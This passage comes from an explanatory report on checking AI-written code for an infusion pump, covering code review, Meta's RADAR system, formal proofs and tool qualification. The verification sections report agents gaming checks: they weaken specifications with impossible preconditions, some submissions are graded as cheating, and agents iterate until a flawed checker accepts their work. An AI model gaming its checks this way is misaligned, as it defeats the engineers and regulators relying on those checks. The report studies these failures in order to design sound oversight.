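That shortfall doesn't prove automation bias, since ChatGPT may have found the issues that people find easily. The range of lines the developers commented on is better evidence, because starting from ChatGPT's reviews seems to have narrowed their search. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code between them, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, even though their reviews reported more issues on average (11.8 instead of 7.7). About 7.1 of the 11.8 came from ChatGPT, so the developers added fewer than five of their own.

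The estimated effect of ChatGPT's reviews on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but with so few reviews, the odds could also have halved or doubled. A current model would surely mention more than 42% of the issues. The developers who started from the complete list usually kept all of it, so a better AI reviewer would raise the total number of issues found, though mostly by adding the issues it found itself. Neither ChatGPT's reviews nor the complete list saved the developers time or made them more confident.

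Every AI review in this experiment reported at least one issue. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes an engineer at a company that used an AI reviewer, who feared that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The narrower search in Tufano and colleagues' experiment makes that plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. An AI review that compared the pump's code with its specification would not mention concentration, and a tired engineer could easily take that as a reason not to ask about it.

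People don't always let AI output through, though. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-generated fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. When Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to click to see them, the delay disappeared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five earlier experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when checking it was easy or the stakes were high. The pump's manufacturer could make checking easy by giving the reviewer a table of the dose per hour that the routine allows at each bag strength.

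Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This keeps the person's search separate from the AI's but gives up any time the AI might have saved, which is very little for the pump's ten lines.

### How RADAR lets changes skip human review

Large companies have far more code to review. At Meta, the amount of code in each change that people merged grew by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Each developer therefore probably produces roughly three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

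*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a May paper from the company, describes its response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). RADAR lets some changes merge without human review and sends the rest to people. A change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR sorts the change by who or what wrote it. Scripts that apply one fixed, vetted edit across the codebase can skip the later AI review. An AI agent's "runbook", a stored set of instructions for one kind of task, qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed them. Human authors need a suitable role and an on-call rota.
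2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to open-source code, to code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or to anything that requires additional reviewers.
3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Changes from the most trusted runbooks must rank among the safest 50%, those from other AI sources among the safest 20%, and those from people among the safest 5%. Each part of the company can adjust these limits, and one effectively ignores the score for changes written by bots.
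4. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security problem sends the change to a person.
5. Deterministic checks, including the automated builds and tests, must give acceptable results.

A bot's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

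RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%.

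### Safe changes or a safe process?

RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so they would probably have caused few incidents whoever reviewed them. We therefore can't conclude that RADAR is fifty times safer than human review.

The risk score alone could produce much of the gap. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then include the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the rate among the flagged changes, even before any review. RADAR's usual limits are stricter, and its other rules exclude still more changes.

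The published rates may also slightly understate how often changes merged by RADAR cause incidents or are reversed, because Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes it reviewed, not just those it merged. If the incidents and reversals come only from merged changes, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. The reversal rate would then be just over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

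To compare the two kinds of review, Meta would have to send some of the eligible changes to people at random. It hasn't done this, but according to a footnote in the paper, domain experts examined all the incidents and, if I read the loose wording correctly, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is better evidence about the value of human review than the fiftieth is, although the company's own staff made the judgement in hindsight.

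The figures still show where human attention adds least. Even a perfect human reviewer of RADAR's changes could have prevented only the incidents they caused, and they caused about a fiftieth as many per change as other changes did after their usual review. This conclusion doesn't depend on random assignment, because it concerns only the changes that RADAR selected. Any spare reviewer time at Meta would almost certainly be better spent on something else.

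Adams and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or reverse a harmless change as a precaution, and when several changes merge close together it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. The eligibility rules and the mix of changes also shifted during the rollout. RADAR's risk score limit went from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, so the stable safety figures are not a clean test of the looser limit. Other companies may also lack Meta's extensive automated tests and gradual releases, and a faulty pump is much harder to spot and withdraw than a faulty web page.

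### Review everything, or review by risk?

The strongest evidence for having people review every change is that AI reviewers still miss bugs that people catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 review tasks from the history of 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged. On a further 800 tasks from one company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

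The same study also supports the other side. The AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after merging, which any earlier review had missed. Across both kinds of bug, the best model's catch rate rose from 47.7% in February to 71.9% in July. Yang and colleagues conclude that people are still needed, but advise companies to put more effort into complex changes, where AI reviewers do worst.

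Supporters of universal review reasonably object to that advice because a simple change can do a lot of harm. The pump's routine is ten tidy lines, so a score based on size or complexity would probably rank it among the safest changes of the week. An AI reviewer might also miss the fault. Bhati (2026) favours review by risk in *Beyond Code Generation*, but asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

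Reviewing every change has benefits besides finding defects. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concern defects or improvements to the code, while people also ask questions, discuss testing and pass on knowledge. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, told LeadDev that she worries about code in production that neither its author nor its reviewer understands. Adams and colleagues think RADAR has so far caused little loss of shared knowledge at Meta, but say this could change as it handles more. Houck reports that developers want AI to raise issues but not to merge code by itself.

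The best argument against universal review is that a rule cannot ensure that the person approving a change has paid attention to it. Honeycomb's security controls require a person to review every change, and Fong-Jones says that people who review code all day get tired and start "stamping" everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar decline in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Regular contributors submitted far more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024 (a median increase of 183%), while the share of changes with a human review and the number of human comments per thousand lines both fell. Attention declined for AI-written changes and for other changes.

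AI review tools don't seem to have relieved the pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI for reviewing. Those people reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who hadn't, though this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Bhati argues that having a person read every line limits output to what people can read, but some would consider that limit sensible for a pump.

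Whether reviewing every change catches more defects than reviewing only the risky ones depends on how well a company can identify risky changes and how much extra time raises the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 100 changes. Twenty look risky and contain 40 defects, and the other 80 contain 4. If the reviewer spends six minutes on every change and catches 30% of all the defects, the total is about 13. If the reviewer instead spends half an hour on each risky change and catches 60% of the defects there, the total is 24. The low-risk changes would have to contain 40 defects for reviewing everything to catch as many. But if the extra time raised the catch rate only to 33%, both policies would catch about 13.

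Little research has tested whether reviewers find more defects when they spend longer on a check. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment took longer when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion, but Khojah and colleagues can't say whether participants found anything by looking longer at labelled code. A company could test this by planting defects in its own changes and varying how much time reviewers get.

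The calculation also counts all defects equally, which is wrong for a pump. The manufacturer should sort changes first by what the code controls, then by how likely they are to contain a mistake. A change to the colour of a menu doesn't need a half-hour review. Any change that can affect the dose, however safe it looks, should go to an engineer who works out the correct dose from the requirement before opening the code or the AI's review of it.

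## Checking generated code with proofs and other small trusted checkers

An engineer can work out the correct dose by hand for a few bags and a few requests, but a mathematical proof can cover every combination of request, dose limit and concentration, and a computer can check the proof. If the checking program is sound, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, so an AI system that is often wrong can still supply code that deserves a lot of confidence.

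### Why a small checker can make up for a bad generator

A proof, like a hard sudoku, can take much longer to find than to check. Finding one may take ingenuity and many failed attempts, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows a rule of logic. A program that does this can be short enough for experts to examine closely, which nobody can do with a large language model. If the program never accepts a wrong proof, a bad generator wastes only time and computing.

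Engineers used this idea long before AI wrote code. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. The recipient's computer works out from the program and the rule what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone alters the program in transit so that it breaks the rule, no proof will pass. The recipient has to trust the rule and the checking software, but not the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

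*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, does something similar for compilers. Proving that a compiler translates every possible program correctly is a huge job. After each run, a validator instead tries to prove that the output behaves the same as the source code. The pump manufacturer could then use a compiler with bugs, as long as the validator rejected the bad builds. The validator will sometimes also reject a good build because it can't find a proof, and somebody then has to investigate.

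An AI model can write both the code and the proof, and a tool such as Dafny or Lean checks them. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier turns claims about a program into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. Lean is a language for both programs and proofs. Large and possibly faulty tools may help to build a Lean proof, but a small program called the *kernel* rechecks every step. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, lists several independent kernels that can check the same proof. Lean is closer to the ideal of a small checker than Dafny, because Dafny relies on a large solver whose reasoning is not normally checked.

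### One property of the pump, from specification to proof

The property is that the patient never receives more than the maximum dose per hour. The routine below uses whole numbers, because not-a-number exists only among the floating-point values that computers use for fractions. Flow is in microlitres per hour, the maximum dose in nanograms per hour, and concentration in nanograms per microlitre, so a bag at 2 mg/mL has a concentration of 2,000. In Dafny, the specification and code could look like this:

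```
method CapFlow(request: nat, maxDose: nat, concentration: nat)
    returns (flow: nat)
  requires concentration > 0
  ensures flow <= request
  ensures concentration * flow <= maxDose
{
  var limit := maxDose / concentration;
  if request > limit { flow := limit; } else { flow := request; }
}
```

`nat` means a non-negative whole number. The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the calling code must guarantee. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which the routine must guarantee in return. The second postcondition is the requirement in mathematical form, and whoever writes it has to include the concentration.

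Dafny must establish both postconditions for every input that meets the precondition. Whole-number division rounds down, so

concentration × limit ≤ maxDose

If the request is larger than the limit, the routine returns the limit. That is less than the request, and the line above shows that the dose is within the maximum. If the request is not larger than the limit, the routine returns the request, and

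concentration × request ≤ concentration × limit ≤ maxDose

There are no other cases, so the proof is complete. Dafny's solver looks for an argument like this by itself, but it may need a hint because such solvers often struggle with products of two unknowns. An AI system can supply the hint. If the hint is wrong, the verification fails, so Dafny does not accept a faulty proof.

For a maximum of 5 mg per hour, a 2 mg/mL bag and a request for 8 mL per hour, the limit is 5,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2,500 microlitres, or 2.5 mL, which matches the engineer's hand calculation.

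### What the proof still relies on

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold. For the pump, it has at least five parts:

- The specification has to express what the patient needs. A proof of the original flow cap would have been just as valid as this one.
- The checker has to reject wrong proofs. In Dafny, that includes the translation into formulas and the solver.
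- The compiler has to preserve the meaning of the verified code. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit number on the pump's processor stops at about 4.3 billion, which is 4.3 grams of drug per hour. A larger maximum would wrap round to a small one unless the specification rules it out.
- The runtime, the library code that handles jobs such as memory and input while the program runs, has to work.
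- The surrounding code has to use the routine properly. If a barcode reader passes on the strength of the previous bag, or another routine sends a flow straight to the motor, the proof remains valid and the patient gets the wrong dose.

### Where bugs turn up around verified code

CompCert is a C compiler whose main transformations have machine-checked proofs. In 2011, researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and reported 325 bugs in total. In CompCert, they found six bugs in the unverified front end that produced wrong output. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

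CompCert's verified optimisation stages had none of the bugs that Csmith found in the same part of every other compiler it tested. CompCert's developer later extended the verified part, and Csmith found no wrong output from the newest version in about six processor-years of testing.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers. According to MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, the problems were in the interfaces between verified and unverified code, in specifications that guaranteed too much or too little, and in the use of the verification tools. A proof about messages between computers, for instance, assumes that the operating system sends those messages as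 described.

A similar pattern appeared in April 2026 in software that AI had both written and proved correct. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent searched for bugs in a copy with the theorems removed, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran nearly 106 million tests with automatically generated inputs over about 19 hours.

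The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the requested size of any array. If the requested size is the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then writes far more data than the allocated space can hold. A malicious 156-byte file was enough to cause this. The tests also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it and used the size stated in a file without checking it.

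The CompCert and lean-zip tests both covered verified and unverified code, so the pattern isn't just a result of where people looked. But the lean-zip tests mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they are much weaker evidence that lean-zip's output is always correct.

Checkers have bugs too. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) reports a flaw in the Lean kernel, fixed in July, that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, including false ones. The flaw was discovered through a bogus, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that the same bogus proof had passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's flaw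 because it is partly translated from that kernel. Users of an up-to-date nanoda were safe, so a second checker helped only if it was written independently and kept up to date. *The Lean Language Reference* lists further soundness fixes in another release.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside Lean's kernel. Lean lets users settle a claim by running compiled code, which is faster but adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one operation on text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gave an empty result. The security firm settled the same question both ways and so proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. Lean's list of the theorem's assumptions did show the dependence on compiled code. The pump manufacturer should read that list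 before accepting a proof and reject any assumption it hasn't approved.

An honest engineer is unlikely to hit either flaw by accident. But an agent that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work may find such a flaw even if nobody intends it to, so the manufacturer should protect the checker as if the generator were hostile.

### How well AI writes verified code

The success rate depends heavily on how much of the work is already done. The table gives the best results from two papers published in June and August 2026.

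| Benchmark | Supplied to the AI | Left for the AI to write | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Specification and code | Missing proof hints | 725 of 782 (92.7%) |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Specification | Code and proof | 141 of 250 (56.4%) |
| Vero | Specifications for whole Lean projects | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 (63%) |

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads the Dafny verifier's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of programming contest problems, the agent solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% overall in a single attempt without feedback.

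Success rates also depend on the verification language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model solved 76% of a set of 157 tasks in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a verifier for Rust.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on projects with many interdependent parts. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, since code with an unproved specification could still have a bug. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects, and at a lower setting it completed two. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few general facts about the project, which the agent never found. Each run had a 90-minute limit and newer models have come out since, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

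Agents also sacrifice speed to make their code easier to prove. Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems on the original contest tests, and only 38 passed. The rest ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no speed requirements, and some of the delay came from Dafny's translation into Python. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which the agent's code was correct but used a simpler, less efficient algorithm than the benchmark's reference version. A pump that calculates the right dose a minute late has still failed, so its specification needs a time limit, and showing that the code meets it requires a different kind of proof.

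These benchmarks supply the specification, but in the pump's pipeline the AI drafts it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model that is good at writing specifications and at coding from supplied ones isn't necessarily good at the whole task. It may write a reasonable specification but be unable to prove that its own code meets it, or it may choose one that is easy to prove but requires too little of the code.

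### When a proof succeeds and the program is wrong

The specification of `CapFlow` is too weak. A routine that always returns zero satisfies both postconditions, because zero never exceeds the request and delivers no drug. Dafny would verify it, and the patient would go untreated. One more postcondition closes this gap:

ensures flow == request || concentration * (flow + 1) > maxDose

The routine must now return either the full request or the largest whole-number flow that keeps the dose within the maximum.

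A specification can also be *vacuous*, leaving the verifier nothing to prove. Suppose one engineer, thinking in milligrams per millilitre, adds a precondition that the concentration is at most 10, and another, thinking in nanograms per microlitre, adds one that it is at least 100. No concentration meets both, so Dafny will accept any code, including a routine that returns the request unchanged. Dafny would report that the preconditions can't be met if it also verified the calling code, but unverified calling code would still run.

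Engineers can test a specification much as they test code, by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong. For the 2 mg/mL bag and a request for 8 mL per hour, the improved specification should accept 2,500 microlitres and reject 5,000 and zero. As with tests of code, the expected answers have to come from the original requirement. Engineers can also break the code on purpose, for instance by deleting the comparison with the limit, and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover what they broke.

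Ye and colleagues let agents challenge specifications that looked impossible to satisfy. An agent could submit a checked proof that the reference code breaks the specifications, that no program could satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another even though each can be satisfied alone. These challenges exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method works only for specifications that demand too much. It would not catch the pump's weak specification, which even a program that always returns zero would satisfy. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't establish that a specification is complete or matches what people intended.

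Breen and colleagues had an AI judge compare their 250 specifications with the original problem statements, and it flagged 14 (5.6%) for correction. The problems were short and self-contained, with published statements. Requirements for medical software are usually vaguer, so specifications based on them may well have a higher error rate.

An agent can also weaken the specification while it works. Breen and colleagues reject any file that drops one of the original conditions or uses a command that tells Dafny to assume something without proof. An agent could still keep every original condition and add an impossible precondition, so they also require the supplied specification to stay unmodified. An AI reviewer then looks for tricks such as redefining a term so that it is always true. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the grader rejected a submission as cheating for 14% of the specifications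 that GPT-5.5 left unproved.

### FORGE and the verification of ordinary Java

Few companies write products in Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a pipeline published in June that lets an AI write ordinary Java and verifies models extracted from the code. The developer writes structured requirements, and the AI writes Java in a restricted style. FORGE then converts the code into a state machine, which describes the modes a controller can be in and what makes it switch between them.

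Three verifiers check the result. Dafny checks conditions on individual transitions. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for ways it can get stuck or loop forever without responding. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that every mode has some permitted operation and that certain facts always hold. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the AI, which revises the Java and tries again.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for chemical leaks. Each controller had 221 to 618 lines of Java. All 15 runs with verifier feedback passed every verifier within two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. In another 15 runs, the AI received compiler and conversion errors but no verifier results, and its final code always failed at least one verifier.

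It's less clear how many dangerous faults the feedback removed. Every attempt at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the verification languages, a fault unrelated to safety. In the leak detector, Isabelle flagged a final mode with no operations, but Wei and colleagues describe the Java code's behaviour there as benign.

Early versions of FORGE also generated some conditions that were just "true", which the verifiers passed without proving anything. Wei and colleagues replaced these and added an audit for two forms of trivially true condition, one in Dafny and one in Isabelle. The audit is a useful safeguard against empty proofs, but a non-trivial condition can still be the wrong one.

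FORGE generates its Dafny conditions from the Java code, so if the AI had written a flow cap for the pump, the conditions would probably describe a flow cap too. A separate step checks that each requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues say it catches only missing implementations, not incorrect ones. All three verifiers depend on the same interpretation of the Java code, so an error in that interpretation could make all three results wrong.

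For now, Wei and colleagues describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". They don't claim that FORGE certifies anything. They have no proof that the extracted models mean the same as the Java, and nobody has qualified the conversion tools under a safety standard. They say certification would also need, among other things, validation of the requirements, independence and a review of the assurance case.

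### A simple channel that may be perfect

Proof can also support a second system that runs alongside the main one. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of two systems can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody would believe a claim that it contains no faults. Its target was to fail on at most one in a thousand *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software, so its design might contain no faults.

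Multiplying the failure rates of two faulty systems to get the probability that both fail requires the systems to fail independently, an assumption that experiments have repeatedly contradicted. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system is imperfect instead of its failure rate. For a complex system A and a simple system B, pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB is the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

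The pair can't fail if A works, and it can't fail if B is perfect. The only remaining case is that A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

This assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The right-hand side can be split up:

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and has no connection with which demand happens to arrive. If pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A fails on this demand. The first factor is therefore pA, and

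P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The bound holds even if the two systems' faults overlap completely, so it does not require them to fail independently. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

"Perfect" has to mean that B never causes a critical failure in use. A valid proof doesn't guarantee this, because its specification may be wrong. An assessor can still treat the proof as strong evidence of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a thoroughly verified system has a probability of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

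For the pump, B could be a small verified monitor that calculates the dose from the flow and concentration and stops the motor if the dose is too high. It should check the dose itself, not the main software's internal specification. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because fuel wasn't reaching them from other tanks. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them still counted as healthy. Unlike a reactor, which is safe when shut down, a stopped pump may endanger a patient who depends on a steady supply of the drug, so the manufacturer also has to limit false alarms.

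### When beliefs about the two channels depend on each other

Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirement, in which case B may be wrong too.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the requirement. If they did, pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01. If they didn't, pA is 0.1 and B is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1. The averages are about 0.002 for pA and 0.02 for pB, and their product is about 4 in 100,000. But averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 1 in 1,000, which is about 25 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a misunderstanding.

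Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both systems, and assuming that such a fault makes both fail every time:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB if there is no common fault. The formula works only if C is large enough to account for all the links between the assessor's beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a C of one in 100,000, which matches a limit that Britain's nuclear industry recommends for claims about common faults. With PA at one in a thousand and PB at one in a hundred, the bound is then about two in 100,000. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C would then make up most of the total.

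Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a bound that doesn't require C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The calculation multiplies the two failure limits and adds the doubts of 5% and 10%. The bound holds however the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are linked, but it gives no estimate of the failure rate in the other 15% of cases. A regulator who needs an average risk would have to find another way to limit the failure rate in those cases.

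### Why the bound doesn't carry over to development checks

The same formula may not hold for a pipeline. If an AI writes wrong code 10% of the time and there is a 1% chance that the checker has a flaw, the formula implies that wrong code gets through at most 0.1% of the time.

That can be true for a single attempt by an AI that ignores the checker. But coding agents read the errors the checker reports and revise their work until it passes. These revisions may lead an agent towards a flaw in the checker, whereas the reactor's demands at Sizewell B don't adapt to weaknesses in the secondary system. If the agent always finds the flaw when there is one, wrong code gets through 1% of the time, and the 10% no longer lowers that rate.

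C, the term for common faults, is also much larger in a pipeline. Littlewood and Rushby could argue for a tiny C because both shutdown systems have to meet a few critical safety requirements that people have studied at length. The pump's code and its proof both depend on one short specification, and the assessor had 10% doubt about it. With C at 0.1, the bound is above 10% however good the generator and the checker are.

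A shutdown system is also in place for every demand, while a development check runs only before release. If the checker wrongly accepts a routine, that routine runs on the ward with no backup to stop it from causing an overdose, and the same defect can cause overdoses repeatedly. To benefit from the formula, the manufacturer would have to build the verified monitor into the pump and give it its own reading of the concentration.

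## When a generator or checker must be qualified

If a proof checker accepts the pump's routine, a regulator who relies on that result also relies on the checker. Some safety standards therefore require *tool qualification*, which is evidence that a development or verification tool can be relied on for a stated use. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide to the aviation rules, explains that a company qualifies a tool only for a particular context. A company therefore cannot qualify a compiler or an AI model once for every purpose.

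Whether a tool needs this evidence depends on two probabilities:

chance that a tool's error reaches the product = chance that the tool makes the error × chance that every later step misses that error

A generator can introduce a defect, and a checker can overlook one. Qualification is evidence that a tool rarely makes such errors. The manufacturer does not need to qualify a tool if later steps would reliably catch its errors.

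### Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers tools. Both date from December 2011. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts them in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and its European counterpart, EASA, accepts them in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), but neither requires them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) still cites DO-330 and the FAA document as the process for qualifying aviation tools.

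DO-178C gives each program a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. The level determines how many objectives the company must meet and how many of them require independence, which means that a tool or someone other than an item's developer verifies the item. By the usual count, 30 of the 71 objectives at level A require independence, compared with 18 of 69 at level B, 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D. This requirement separates development from verification organisationally, but it does not ensure that the two fail independently.

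A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, according to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, a consultancy's guide. DO-178C sorts such tools by three criteria, which LDRA, a maker of testing tools, sets out:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
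- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the company uses its result to drop or reduce some other verification or development step.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the tool's own task.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
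|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a static analysis tool checks that the pump's code follows the coding rules. If the manufacturer relies on it only for that, criterion 3 applies. If the manufacturer also drops some tests because the tool found no possible division by zero, criterion 2 applies. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them. TQL-4 therefore requires a description of everything the tool does and verification that the tool complies with it. At TQL-5, the description only has to cover the functions the user needs.

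If an AI system writes a checker and nobody verifies the checker's code, the AI may need qualification too. *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a paper from an industry user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, calls for this when the checker is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, but not at TQL-5. The forum's papers aren't official policy, but on this reading a manufacturer could use an AI-written TQL-5 checker without qualifying the AI. The checker would still have to pass its own qualification tests.

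### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, accounts for later checks more explicitly. The chipmaker Renesas describes how part 8 of the 2018 edition derives a *tool confidence level* (TCL) from the tool's impact (TI) and the chance of detecting its errors (TD).

A tool is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could not introduce or miss an error that affects safety, and TI2 otherwise. Analog Devices, another chipmaker, gives the detection ratings. A tool is TD1 if there is high confidence that something will prevent or detect its erroneous output, TD2 if there is medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

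| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, the recommended qualification methods also depend on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be. According to a chip design tool supplier's article in Semiconductor Engineering, validating the tool is acceptable at every level of danger.

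The ratings are words rather than catch rates, so much depends on what counts as "high" confidence. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, from a company that qualifies tools, warns that a TCL1 rating often depends on the user catching every error the tool might make. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, so relying on a person to look at the output is weak support for TD1.

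### Four uses of AI on the pump

Medical software has its own rules, so neither standard governs the pump. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) names IEC 62304 as the medical-device standard alongside DO-178C and ISO 26262. The aviation and car rules still help show which uses of AI need more evidence. The table treats the pump's routine as if it were level A aircraft software or a safety-related car part. The ratings are approximate, and a regulator might disagree with some.

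| Use of AI | What would find the AI's errors | Aviation | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts code that people and trusted tools then fully verify | The later verification | No qualification | TCL1 |
| Writes tests that nobody reviews | Other checks, for some errors | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 |
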